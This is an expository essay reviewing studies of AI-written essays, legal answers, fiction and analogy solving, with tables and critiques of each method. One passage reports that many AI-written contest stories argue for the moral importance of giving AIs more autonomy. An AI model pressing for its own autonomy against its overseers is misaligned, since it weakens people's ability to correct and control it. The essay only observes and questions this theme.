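Another informal test, by the essayist Richard Hanania in 2026, has a similar weakness. In *Can AI Replace Me Already?*, he wrote two opinion pieces, had Claude Opus 4.7 and ChatGPT write their own versions, and asked readers which version was his. His prompts told the models which arguments to make. One asked for a comparison between a Senate candidate in Maine and Donald Trump, and supplied the similarities. A model could pass the test by imitating his prose style, since he had already done most of the work of choosing and connecting the ideas. Herbold and colleagues tested argument better, even with a much weaker model, because they gave it only topics.

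### Longer essays and machine graders

Longer work gives a model more chances to contradict itself and takes much more effort to judge. In *Can I Do Better Than AI* (2026), ChatGPT wrote a 3,260-word medical literature review in 15 minutes, while a third-year medical student took about seven and a half hours to write one of similar length on the same topic. The researchers checked all 42 of ChatGPT's references and found them genuine, but they also found that parts of the review lacked depth, especially where the science was complex. ChatGPT reached the target length only when they divided the work into 12 steps with separate prompts, so they supplied some of the structure. With only one review on each side, the comparison is weak evidence of what usually happens.

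ChatGPT gave its own review a mark of 85%, using the same criteria it had received for writing the essay. A model that misunderstands a criterion when writing may misunderstand it in the same way when marking.

Using a different model as the judge is better, and Salinas and colleagues did this carefully. They wanted to rank nine more systems without asking the professors for thousands of extra judgements, so they had Meta's Llama-4 Maverick choose between answers. First they tested it on 754 answer pairs that the professors had judged. For each professor, they checked how often that professor and Llama each agreed with the majority of the other professors. Llama agreed with the majority as often as the typical professor did.

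That result is respectable, but agreement is easy to achieve when one side usually wins. A judge that always chose the model over the professor, without reading the answers, would agree with an individual human vote about 75% of the time. A harder test is whether a machine grader can recognise the minority of cases in which experts preferred the human answer.

Llama then made 42,652 comparisons, ranking Claude Opus 4.7 first and every model above the professors. It also rated Gemini 2.5 Flash well above the same model with its reasoning switched off, which is more direct evidence that reasoning improves such answers than any comparison with people. But Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. The professors had never judged the newer models, and Llama's verdicts alone can't establish whether Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers were worse or Llama judges answers differently from the professors.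 Model judges also tend to favour longer answers, answers in a certain position, and answers from their own model family, though the last bias doesn't apply here because no Llama model competed.

Llama is a single judge, so thousands of its comparisons give a very precise measure of only its own preferences. A panel of people can disagree, and their disagreement shows which questions have no settled standard and which answers only some experts find convincing.

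Average marks can also hide disagreement. *Exploring the potential of artificial intelligence to enhance the writing* (2024) reports that GPT-4's marks for medical students' papers did not differ significantly from human marks, while GPT-3.5's did. If a teacher gives two papers 60 and 80, and a machine gives them 80 and 60, the averages are identical but the papers are ranked in opposite order. A machine grader needs to match human marks on individual essays, including unusual ones, before anyone can rely on it.

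### From preference to reasoning

Readers can prefer a text that lacks something an argument needs. Jiang and Hyland found in 2025 that ChatGPT's argumentative essays address the reader less than students' essays do. Writers address a reader when they ask a question or say "you may think", and this is often how they introduce an objection, though an essay can also answer objections without saying "you". Herbold and colleagues measured a related feature, phrases such as "I think" that mark a claim as the writer's own opinion. The students used few of these phrases and GPT-4 used almost none, yet the teachers gave GPT-4 higher marks. Judging by the marks, the teachers either did not miss these phrases or thought other qualities outweighed them.

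The judges in the law study knew the subject, and most of them chose the models' answers in all four categories, so those answers are unlikely to have been regularly wrong about the law. The study is good evidence that the models could produce short legal explanations that experts find acceptable, and often better than a colleague's quick reply. It doesn't show how the models arrived at them. Salinas and colleagues argue that models cannot answer hypotheticals by retrieving memorised responses, because the invented facts are not usually in the training text. But the swim to Alcatraz closely resembles a standard classroom example, in which someone offers $100 for walking across the Brooklyn Bridge and withdraws the offer when the walker is halfway. A model that had learned the usual discussion of the bridge example would need to change little except the setting.

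NotebookLM had the casebook but did no better than plain Gemini, even on questions that the casebook answered. This also suggests that the models already knew the material. Salinas and colleagues give that as one possible explanation, and another is that long documents may have distracted the system.

Another of the 40 questions is a better test of reasoning. It changes *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a well-known case in which a court enforced the sale of a farm, although the seller said he had been joking, because the buyer had reasonably taken him seriously. In the changed version, the buyer overhears the sellers whispering that the deal is a joke and decides to hold them to it anyway, so the reason for the original ruling no longer applies. An answer that repeats the ruling misses the decisive fact, however well written it is. A win rate averaged over 40 questions cannot show how often a model made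 that mistake. To measure that, a user could run repeated trials with both versions of the case, as with the choir analogy.

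## Stories and accounts built from many sources

The law professors compared answers of about a hundred words, where there are few chances for one part to contradict another. There are many more in even a short story. Suppose a ferryman's daughter fears her father will sail into a storm, so she takes the drain plug out of the family boat on Monday evening. Her brother, who doesn't know, takes the boat out on Tuesday, and it fills with water.

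The writer has to keep track of causes. The boat sinks because the plug is missing, so nobody can later find the plug in place. The brother can't reproach his sister until he learns what she did, and her motive makes no sense unless the storm warning came before Monday evening. The writer also has to keep track of what readers have been led to expect. If the first page describes a flare pistol in the boat's locker in detail, readers expect it to matter, and they may feel cheated if the brother shouts for help and never thinks of it.

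A good page is weak evidence of a good plot, because many of a plot's requirements connect passages that are far apart. Ten facts form 45 pairs that could clash, and a hundred facts form 4,950. The facts in most pairs are unrelated, but the writer has to notice the pairs that are related. A writer can also open an intriguing mystery on one page without knowing the solution. Most reader studies use very short texts, which limits what they can show about plot.

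### What readers prefer

*Bot or not*, a study by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, appeared in the journal *Judgment and Decision Making* in August 2026. In its first experiment, 1,682 adults each read one of six stories and rated its quality and how absorbing it was. Three of the stories came from literary magazines and collections, and ChatGPT wrote the other three to match them. The researchers told some readers that a person had written their story and others that an AI had, whether or not this was true.

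Readers rated ChatGPT's stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement than human stories, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026), and labeling a story as human-written added about 3%. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's stories with a human label got the highest ratings. If the two effects add up, readers would still have rated a correctly labeled ChatGPT story slightly higher than a correctly labeled human one, because the label affected ratings less than the text did.

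The prejudice is also hard to remove. Justin Berg, co-author of a series of experiments described in the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, says he and his colleagues tried changing a story's perspective, making the AI seem more human, and presenting the work as a collaboration, but nothing reliably reduced the penalty.

Sears and Weisberg's other two experiments gave each participant a human story and a ChatGPT story and asked which was which. *ChatGPT обошёл людей в эксперименте на качество рассказов* (2026) gives the results as 39.93% correct among 424 people and 51.97% among 481. Only the second result is consistent with guessing, although press reports treated both as evidence that people can't tell the difference. If 424 people guessed at random, they would do as badly as the first group less than one time in ten thousand. Many in that group probably noticed a difference but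 assumed that a person had written the story they liked better. The Indian Express' *AI-written stories fool readers just fine* reports that participants who relied on the language or on their own enjoyment tended to guess wrong, which fits this explanation.

The second experiment on guessing took place months later, when more people had come across AI writing. Participants who said they knew AI systems well guessed better, but those who said they knew literature well did not.

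Like the *New York Times* quiz, the study used very few texts, so one slow or confusing human story could account for much of the gap. By contrast, Appel, Malecki and colleagues collected 200 stories, some from ChatGPT and the others from 100 students, and gave each of 380 readers one story. They found no difference in novelty or entertainment, but readers of ChatGPT's stories felt less transported into them. The researchers attribute this to ChatGPT's sparing use of personal pronouns. Stories with fewer words like "she" and "his" may focus less on individual characters.

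The two studies used different writers, prompts and questions for readers, so their results don't strictly conflict. Sears and Weisberg suggest that readers liked ChatGPT's stories because the stories were fluent, easy to follow and upbeat. Those qualities are pleasant in a five-minute story but might become tiresome in a novel, and they have little to do with whether the plot is coherent.

### Trained readers and trained models

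General readers and trained writers can disagree sharply about the same prose. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked writers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) in creative writing to imitate 50 celebrated authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. For 30 of the authors, the researchers also fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works. Then 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 other college-educated readers made 10,920 blind choices between a human excerpt and a model's, judging which was closer to the author's style and which was better written.

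The paper reports odds ratios, which look more dramatic than the choices behind them. Each ratio compares the odds of choosing the model's text with the odds of choosing the human one. If readers choose the model with probability p, the ratio is

(p / (1 − p))²

Among the MFA-trained readers, the quality ratio for prompted models was 0.13, which Chakrabarty and colleagues describe as a preference of about eight to one for human writing. By this formula, they still chose the model's text about 27% of the time. The formula also reproduces the paper's percentages for the fine-tuned models.

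| Share of choices won by the model | Prompted | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained readers, style | 29% | 74% |
| MFA-trained readers, quality | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 57% | 70% |

Fine-tuning therefore reversed the experts' preference, though the resulting lead on quality was modest. The experts also agreed with one another far more than the general readers did. On the quality of prompted text, the experts' agreement was 0.41, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, while the general readers' was only 0.08. So even when a narrow majority of general readers favors one kind of text, they may hardly agree on which excerpts are better.

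Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the reversal to the loss of quirks such as clichés. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted excerpts, MFA-trained readers disliked those that Pangram scored as most likely to be AI-written, but clichés and other measured features of style accounted for only about 16% of that link. The readers may have been responding to subtler faults. They may also have marked excerpts down because they recognised a model's prose, in which case the comparison was not fully blind. Some of the readers had written the competing human excerpts, although nobody judged their own.

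The experiment did little to test how well the writers or models could construct a plot, because the prompts specified the content in detail and 450 words is only about a page and a half. Chakrabarty and colleagues chose that length partly because they thought models could not yet balance coherence, theme and plot over thousands of words. Their result is strong evidence that training can give a model a convincing voice, at a median cost of $81 per author, but much weaker evidence about whether the model could have invented events worth telling.

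### Two contests

Writing for a contest is a larger task, since entrants must usually supply a whole story. In spring 2024, the University of California, Santa Barbara held a contest open to work by students, machines, or both together. Park, the head judge, describes it in *Creative Writing and AI* (2026). She and two other judges read 41 short stories without knowing how each had been written. Sixteen were by humans, four were by machines alone, and 21 were collaborations.

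All four machine stories finished in the middle of the ranking. The judges were certain that a model had contributed heavily to "Being Ashore is a Trap", an odd story about sea creatures and a detective, but its writer had spent between 15 and 30 hours on it without any AI. Park concludes that telling human and machine stories apart is virtually impossible, but the judges did not record a guess for every story, and one mistake cannot establish that.

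The winner, Rachel Chang, asked Claude 3 Sonnet what a robot would find interesting about stargazing, then built a plot from the answers. She wrote a draft in a mixture of Chinese and English, had Claude translate it, and revised the result. She also asked Claude for scenery and changes in the robot's emotions. Claude supplied ideas and much of the wording, while Chang decided which ideas belonged in the story and how one led to another. Her win is therefore poor evidence that Claude could have plotted the story alone.

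Most entries, whether by people or machines, followed a familiar plot in which good met evil, someone learned a lesson, and the ending resolved everything. Most entrants were beginners with less than a year of practice, so a middling rank among them is a lower standard than publication in a literary magazine.

Two years later, the company Hyperstition held its Unslop contest for fiction written by AI. rhorst recounts in *Machining Friction* that the company had already published five thousand AI-written novels in which the AI is a friendly companion, and that they were not gripping. The contest was meant to produce better fiction. A critic who had just begun reading the results wrote in The Common Reader's *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest* that the work was "not especially good", though not slop either, and added that much human fiction is the same. ChatGPT rated the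 work very highly. The essayist Gwern thought the best entries were worth reading and, with careful editing, might be worth rereading.

Gwern also noticed that a large fraction of the semifinalists could be read as allegories about chatbots, even though they included urban horror, a martial-arts comedy and creepy fairy tales. Most of the judges had missed this. *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results*, by networked, quotes him describing the stories' usual themes as the powerlessness of AIs and the moral importance of giving them more autonomy. He suspects that models drift towards their own recurring themes over many rounds of writing, even when the prompt changes the genre.

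This hypothesis is interesting, but allegories are easy to find once a reader is looking for them, and a story about a powerless servant can be about many things. The Common Reader points out that a lot of human fiction is covertly about writing. A fair check would be to mix the semifinalists with human stories in the same genres and ask readers who don't know the hypothesis what each one is about.

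Both contests show that a person working with a model can produce a story that judges take seriously. Because they are selected demonstrations, they cannot show how often a model would do so unaided. The Unslop contest also had no human entries for comparison. Its most useful product may be the collection of stories, since readers can notice repetition only by reading many of them together.

### How stories can please and still resemble one another

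Suppose a hundred people each ask a model for a story about a lighthouse keeper who receives a letter. In 70 of the stories, the letter comes from an estranged father, and the keeper forgives him at dawn. The other 30 are split evenly among ten other plots. Readers rate the forgiveness stories 8 out of 10 and the others 7, so the most common plot is also the best liked. But two stories picked at random have about a 49% chance of sharing a plot. If the hundred stories were split evenly among twenty plots, the chance would be about 4%.

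Each of the hundred readers sees only one story, so none has reason to complain. For the same reason, Sears and Weisberg's first experiment could not have detected the lack of variety. Training on people's preferences can reduce variety further. Ratings reward each story separately, so a model is rewarded for repeating a plot that readers reliably like and is not penalized when another reader has just received the same one. *Generative AI mode collapse* calls this loss of variety "mode collapse" and describes it as a side effect of such training.

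In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of repetition. They had GPT-4 and Llama-3 write many alternative continuations of a story and checked how often each plot element recurred. Elements of the models' plots often did, sometimes in quite specific combinations, but the models rarely recreated what the human authors had written. The comparison slightly favours people, because it checks a human plot against a model's alternatives, and other people given the same opening might have repeated one another too.

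Nina Beguš of the University of California, Berkeley came closer to a fair test by comparing stories written by hundreds of people with stories from popular models. She told The Independent that the human stories were far more diverse and referred to particular places and cultures. The models gave slightly changed versions of the same story. The models she tested are now old, though the Unslop entries suggest that stories with more varied details might still be alike underneath.

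Switching to another company's model may not add much variety. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Liwei Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sent open-ended requests to more than 70 models and found that different models often gave strikingly similar answers. When asked for a metaphor about time, they mostly wrote that time is a river or a weaver. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* reports that when people take ideas from models, their stories can become more similar to one another even as each becomes more enjoyable.

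The models' stories also tend to have similar shapes. *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared story arcs, turning points and the rise and fall of emotion in human and model stories. The model stories were uniformly positive and had little tension, while the human ones were more suspenseful and more varied in structure. Suspense and diversity improved considerably when the researchers explicitly built arcs, turning points and emotion into the writing process, so the weakness lay at least partly in what the models did by default. The positive tone may even have helped with casual readers, if Sears and Weisberg are right that people enjoy upbeat stories.

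### Plot holes

A story's predictability does not determine its coherence. Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) tested coherence separately in *Finding Flawed Fictions*. They altered existing stories so that a later event contradicted something established earlier, then asked models to find the contradiction. In the ferryman's story, the altered version might say that the father pulls the plug from the boat's hull on Wednesday, as if his daughter had never touched it, which would seem normal to anyone who had not read the beginning.

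Models at the time struggled with this task, did worse on longer stories, and gained little from extra reasoning. The researchers also used a model to look for holes in stories that models had written or summarised. It detected holes more than 50% more often in the summaries than in the human originals, and more than 100% more often in the generated stories. Because the detector makes mistakes, the comparison is more informative than the absolute numbers. Newer models probably do better, but a model that can't find contradictions in a story will have trouble removing them in revision.

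Stories can also be incoherent in smaller ways than plot holes, such as in their metaphors. Readers accused three of the five winning stories in the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize of being written by AI. An AI detector also flagged them as AI-written, but a separate check by the prize's publisher was inconclusive, according to Digital Trends' *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*. In The Argument's *The literary world is sleepwalking into an AI disaster*, a critic finds that the metaphors in these three stories have no connection with anything that follows, while those in the other two reveal what the narrator knows and has lived through.

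Nobody has established who or what wrote the three stories, and the critic had already decided that AI wrote them, so the critique is not evidence about models in general. The critic does identify a fault that ratings of individual sentences would miss. A striking metaphor raises an expectation, as the flare pistol does, and readers may admire the metaphor before they discover that the story never meets that expectation.

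### Reports built from many documents

The finding about summaries also matters for factual reports. A summary of the ferryman's story that omits the missing plug does not explain the sinking, even if every sentence in it is true. A report can leave out a cause in the same way, and its writer cannot fill the gap by inventing one.

Suppose a model receives twenty documents about a town's decision to close a footbridge, including inspection reports, council minutes and letters. To measure coverage, graders can list the points that a complete report should make, such as that inspectors found rust in March and that the council twice postponed repairs, then calculate the share that the report includes. To measure attribution, they open each document that the report cites and check whether it supports the claim. This is a stricter test than checking that the reference exists. The count of 42 genuine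 references in ChatGPT's medical review establishes only that those references exist.

Contradictions between sources need a separate check. The minutes might give 4 May as the date the bridge closed, while a contractor's letter gives 2 May. A good report includes both dates and either explains the difference or notes that the documents do not resolve it. A report that gives only 4 May can still receive full marks for coverage and attribution, because it includes the closure and cites a document with that date.

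Laban, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) turned the first two measures into a test called *Summary of a Haystack*. They generated collections of documents in which particular points recurred, so they knew exactly which documents supported each one. A system then had to answer a question by summarising the relevant points and citing their sources. The citation score combines precision P, the share of cited documents that belong there, with recall R, the share of supporting documents that the system cited:

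F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

If three documents report the rust and a summary cites four, of which two are correct, precision is 1/2, recall is 2/3 and F₁ is about 0.57. The test multiplies F₁ by how fully the summary covers the point, then averages the results over all the points. A missing point therefore scores zero and lowers the average, however well the summary cites sources for the others.

The researchers estimated that people would score 56%. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus scored below 20% when they had to work through the whole collection, and even systems that had help finding the relevant documents fell at least ten points short of the human estimate. Those models are now several generations old, so their scores may not reflect what current models can do. The human estimate still suggests that this work is hard for people too, and that a report with a few wrong citations may be no worse than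 one written by a tired analyst.

Such a score also depends on which points the graders list. If each point can be found in a single document, a system can do well by extracting facts and arranging them under headings. For the footbridge report, one document records the rust and another records the postponed repairs, but neither may mention that the delay let the rust spread until the bridge was unsafe. To measure synthesis, a grader has to list that connection too and check that the report does not present it as more certain than the documents support.

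## Analogy tests with altered materials

An analogy, like a report on the footbridge, depends on the connections between facts. The psychologist Dedre Gentner set this out in 1983 in her structure-mapping theory. It separates the objects in a situation, such as the sun and the planets, from their attributes, such as heat and colour, and from the relations between them. An analogy carries relations from a familiar situation, the source, to a less familiar one, the target. Teachers compare an atom to the solar system because in both, smaller bodies revolve around a central one that attracts them, but the comparison does not imply that a nucleus is yellow like the sun. In Gentner's theory, relations that depend on one another matter more than isolated ones, so this analogy is stronger because the attraction explains why the smaller bodies revolve.

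Using an analogy takes several steps. Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam (2026), in *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?*, give the example of a company that wants to stop selling drones and charge customers for each hour of flight. Its managers first have to retrieve a source. They may think of razors and blades, because a razor is also a durable product that brings in regular payments. Next they map the source onto their own case, and the comparison starts to fail. A razor company profits from selling blades, while the drone company would have to pay for spare parts itself. Rolls-Royce's "power by the hour" scheme for jet engines fits better, since the manufacturer keeps the engine, earns money when it runs and bears the cost when it doesn't. The managers might infer from this that they will profit most from drones that rarely break down. They would still have to check the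 inference against what they know about drones.

### The same rule in a new order

Letter-string problems, which Douglas Hofstadter devised in the 1980s, test analogy while requiring very little background knowledge. If a b c d becomes a b c e, what does i j k l become? Most people answer i j k m. A model could reach this answer by finding the rule, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. But its training text contains the alphabet many times, and probably many similar puzzles, so a correct answer may depend heavily on memory.

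Now suppose the alphabet runs h r m q t b. If h r m becomes h r q, what does r m q become? In this order q comes after m, so the rule is the same as before. The letter after q is t, so the answer is r m t.

Wrong answers can suggest how a solver reached them. A solver who relies on the ordinary alphabet might answer r m r, because r follows q in that alphabet. One who notices that m and q are four places apart in the ordinary alphabet, and moves q forward by four, gets r m u. One who copies the change literally, by putting q at the end, leaves r m q unchanged. When the test uses the ordinary alphabet, relying on memory and applying the rule give the same answer, so the answer doesn't show which one a solver did.

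The new order adds some work, though, because the solver doesn't know it by heart and has to keep looking up letters in the list. Much of the dispute about these tests is over whether this extra work is part of the analogy.

### People and models on altered tests

In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 could solve analogy problems without being shown solved examples. They gave it word analogies, letter strings, grids of digits and short stories. On most types of letter-string problem, it scored higher than the average of 57 undergraduates, although people did better on the stories. They concluded that GPT-3 appeared to have an emergent ability to reason by analogy, in the broad sense that nobody had trained it for these tasks.

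Damian Hodel and Jevin West soon tried GPT-3 on shuffled alphabets and on strings with larger gaps between the letters, such as i k m o. The model did much worse than people on all but one type of transformation.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, then ran a more systematic version with about 260 people, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet to new positions, or replaced the alphabet with a list of symbols, and the instructions always showed the order to use. On the simplest problems, across the ordinary and altered alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People's accuracy stayed roughly the same across alphabets, while the models' accuracy fell, most of all with symbols.

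The difference was much smaller on harder problems. When the second string also had a different form, for example with every letter doubled, people got 36% right and GPT-3 got 33%, though GPT-3's figure leaves out the symbols. With three such complications, people got 26%. The finding that people, unlike models, cope with unfamiliar alphabets therefore holds mainly for simple problems.

Each digit grid has three rows and three columns, with one cell left blank. For example, if the rows are 2 3 4, 3 4 5, and 4 5 _, the missing number is 6. Webb's team always left the last cell blank. Lewis and Mitchell also put the blank in random positions and, in a separate version, replaced the digits with symbols.

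| Correct answers on digit grids | Original | Blank moved | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

Both models began ahead of people and lost about 33 points when the blank moved. GPT-4 could locate the blank, since it gave the right position in all nine trials. One possible reason for the drop is that an answer in the last cell continues the text, while a blank in the middle requires the model to use the text after it.

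Replacing digits with symbols hardly affected the models' performance, which counts against the idea that they only recognise familiar strings of digits. However, symbols have no natural order, so the researchers had to leave out problems in which the digits go up or down. The remaining problems only require noticing which items repeat or combine.

The stories came from earlier psychological experiments. In one, a mule sees some pears, suspects they are rotten and wants to get some to find out, but can't reach them. In the analogous story, a girl suspects some records are bad and wants to buy them to find out, but can't afford them. In the wrong answer, the same girl wants the records, can't afford them, and then decides they are probably boring. The girl can't afford the records in either story, but her doubt about them makes her want them only in the analogous story.

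GPT-4 chose correctly for all 18 stories when the right answer came first, but for only 13 when it came second. People scored 78% either way. If order made no difference, there would be a one in sixteen chance of all five changed verdicts going in the same direction. The 2023 data contained a similar bias. Averaged over both orders, GPT-4 scored 86%, still higher than people. When Lewis and Mitchell reworded the right answers so that they no longer followed the source sentence by sentence, GPT-4 dropped to 72% and people to 70%. GPT-4 should not favour the story it reads first, but these results don't show that it recognised analogies less often than people did.

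### Whether counting explains the failures

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that GPT-4 fails on shuffled alphabets because it is bad at counting. They argue that the solver has to convert each letter into its position in the list. In the order h r m q t b, changing h r m to h r q means changing 1 2 3 to 1 2 4. The same rule turns r m q (2 3 4) into r m t (2 3 5). Someone who miscounts will get this wrong even if they understand the analogy.

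They tested the explanation with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run computer code. It wrote code to convert letters into positions without being told to, and it solved the problems about as well as people. GPT-4 without code got 21.7% right, and the code-running version got 22.5% when told not to run any code, so the improvement came from running code. A chain of thought helped GPT-4 a little but left it well below people. When they asked GPT-4 directly how far apart two letters were in the new order, it was right only 10.8% of the time.

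Despite that last figure, GPT-4 named the next letter in altered alphabets every time in a check that Lewis and Mitchell ran. The question "What comes after m?" states the relation and asks for the letter, whereas a letter-string problem presents the letters m and q, and the solver has to discover the relation. GPT-4 usually failed at this second task, which is closer to what an analogy requires.

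Lewis and Mitchell could answer this argument in their paper because Webb's team had circulated it before a journal published it. They argue that the problems don't require counting, because a person only has to see that one letter follows another in the list, not know that it is the sixth or the twenty-first. Recognising "next" in an unfamiliar order was the abstraction they wanted to test.

Webb and colleagues give a good answer to the charge that GPT-4 could only repeat solutions it had seen. Its training text probably didn't contain these shuffled alphabets, yet it found a useful way to restate the problem. Its errors also resembled people's, since 38% of them followed a valid but less abstract rule, compared with 39% of people's errors in earlier research. However, the code turned an unfamiliar problem into a very familiar one, a sequence of numbers. Webb and colleagues rightly point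 out that people also solve hard problems by restating them in familiar terms, but most of the people in these studies presumably did so without a computer. The experiment is therefore a poor test of what the network can do alone, though it fairly tests a product that includes a code tool.

The reply also leaves some results unexplained. According to Lewis and Mitchell, code helped less with sorting letters or repairing a broken sequence, and Webb's team didn't try it on symbol alphabets. Trouble with counting can't explain why GPT-4 favoured the first of two stories. It is also unlikely to explain the errors with moved blanks, because GPT-4 could identify where the blanks were.

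### An open model and a group of children

OpenAI withdrew GPT-3 before Lewis and Mitchell had finished their experiments, so other researchers can no longer repeat the 2023 study on the same model. A replication by de Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used Mixtral-8x7B, whose weights are public. They found the same effects on digit grids and stories, so those findings were not peculiar to GPT-3, but Mixtral did not outscore people on letter strings. The replication did not use altered alphabets or moved blanks, so it doesn't help determine whether the models applied rules or relied on memory.

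Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, made the alphabets unfamiliar in a different way. They gave short letter strings to 62 adults, about 40 children aged seven to nine, and several models. The same five problems appeared in the Latin alphabet, in the Greek alphabet, and in an invented list of keyboard symbols that began * @ % !. They told the children that the Greek alphabet and the symbol list were secret codes.

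| Correct answers on letter strings | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

Three of the four models matched or beat the children in the Latin alphabet, but all four did worse than the children with symbols. The children made many mistakes, but they did just as well in an unfamiliar alphabet as in the Latin one.

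Stevenson and colleagues then tested each rule separately. The models could double a letter in any alphabet, which doesn't require knowing the order. With symbols, all of them had trouble moving back one place or forward two. This fits the digit grid results, where symbols didn't hurt performance once the problems about order were removed. The models seem to have trouble applying "before" and "after" to an order they have only just been given, which is a narrower weakness than an inability to draw analogies.

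Moving backwards is hard for people too. The children solved only 38% of the problems that combined it with doubling, about the same as GPT-4o. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), a study of the network parts that carry out such analogies, found the same difficulty in two open models. After seeing two examples, they mostly solved problems that moved a letter forward, but they found moving it back harder. Even in the ordinary alphabet, one of them got the changed letter right only 24% of the time, though it always copied the last, unchanged letter correctly.

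Models and people also made different mistakes. If a b becomes a c c, then g h should become g i i. Models sometimes answered g c c, copying letters from the example instead of applying its relation. Such literal answers made up 5% to 21% of each model's answers, while adults and children gave almost none.

The researchers put the models at a disadvantage by capping each reply at ten tokens, which left no room for written steps. The scores therefore measure only immediate answers, and models may do better when they can work through a problem.

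### Stories that look alike

People need to judge whether one situation is like another more often than they need to continue a string of symbols. *ARN* (Sourati, Ilievski and colleagues, 2023) tested this skill with 1,096 sets of three short stories. In each set, the solver had to choose which of two stories was analogous to the first. Two stories counted as analogous if they illustrated the same proverb.

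Suppose the first story is about a runner who trains through a hard winter and finishes a marathon. The right answer might be about a student who earns a scholarship through long nights in the library, since both stories illustrate "no pain, no gain". The wrong answer might be about a marathon runner who wins because her rival took a wrong turn. This story shares many more surface details with the first, including the race and the runner's goal.

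The researchers varied how closely each candidate resembled the first story on the surface. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Right answer looks | Wrong answer looks | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Different | 94.0% | 98.6% |
| Similar | Similar | 92.5% | 97.2% |
| Different | Different | 57.1% | 96.8% |
| Different | Similar | 29.1% | 91.4% |

In the hardest condition, GPT-4 scored far below the 50% expected from guessing, which means that the resemblance led it to choose the wrong story. Solved examples helped only slightly. In its written explanations, GPT-4 sometimes described the right analogy and then chose the other story.

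The researchers designed this condition to mislead. From the stories that shared the first story's proverb, they chose as the right answer the one that a program for comparing meaning rated least similar to the first. Analogous cases in everyday use often look alike, so a model that relies on resemblance would do better there than 29%. The figures for people come from only two research assistants, who each judged 120 sets. They agreed closely, though, so the right answers were clear to someone who looked for the moral.

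A much smaller and older model, UnifiedQA-11B, got 75% in the hardest condition. Sourati and colleagues suggest that its training on questions of this format helped. But it got only about 61% in the two easy conditions, so its score in the hardest one probably didn't come from better analogical reasoning.

### Rejecting an analogy that doesn't fit

Sen and colleagues asked 199 business-school students and eight models to decide whether an analogy was useful. They first read and summarised two stories. In one, a doctor splits a strong beam of radiation into weaker beams that converge on a tumour. The other is about dolphins and illustrates survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing conclusions only from the cases that remain visible. Each participant then faced a business problem. The radiation story suggested a solution to a factory's supply problem, and the dolphin story showed what was wrong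 with the evidence in a problem about staff training.

As in the test of citations, the researchers measured recall (how often participants used the story that fitted) and precision (how often a story they used did fit). Of the 107 students who received no hint, 16 used the right story and four used the wrong one, so precision was 80% but recall was only 15%.

Other participants received a hint that one of the stories could help. With the hint, the models' recall rose to about 100%, while the students' stayed between 20% and 40%. Without it, almost all the models had a recall close to zero, so Sen and colleagues are too generous when they conclude that models don't miss valid analogies and could serve managers as a source of candidates. A participant could also achieve perfect recall by always claiming to use both stories, but would then have a precision of 50%.

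The hint also improved precision, and the reasoning models among the eight came close to the students, scoring up to about 90%. Some of the simpler mistakes relied only on a shared word, such as turning "targeted beams" into "targeted training programmes". When the reasoning models still went wrong, they more often built a consistent argument on the wrong story. For example, they argued from the splitting of the beam that each department needed its own training because one programme would not suit everyone. This argument overlooks the problem with the evidence, which was what the dolphin story was about, but it sounds sensible enough that a manager might well accept it.

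Sen and colleagues scored the solutions separately, using GPT-5 to check whether each one contained the expected chain of causes. With the hint, the reasoning models solved the problems 60% to 100% of the time, while students solved the factory problem 9% of the time and the training problem 37% of the time. However, the models were no better than students at rejecting a story that didn't fit. The experiment had only two stories and two problems, and it relied on participants to report which story they had used, which a model may not do accurately.

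### Tests of newer models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of Lewis and Mitchell's altered-alphabet problems on a frontier reasoning model of 2026, so the evidence in the dispute still comes from older models. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, a review from May 2026, relies on their results with GPT-4. A current reasoning model would probably do much better, because it can write out each letter's position in its chain of thought, much as GPT-4 did in code. Lewis and Mitchell could still object that this replaces the relation "next" with arithmetic.

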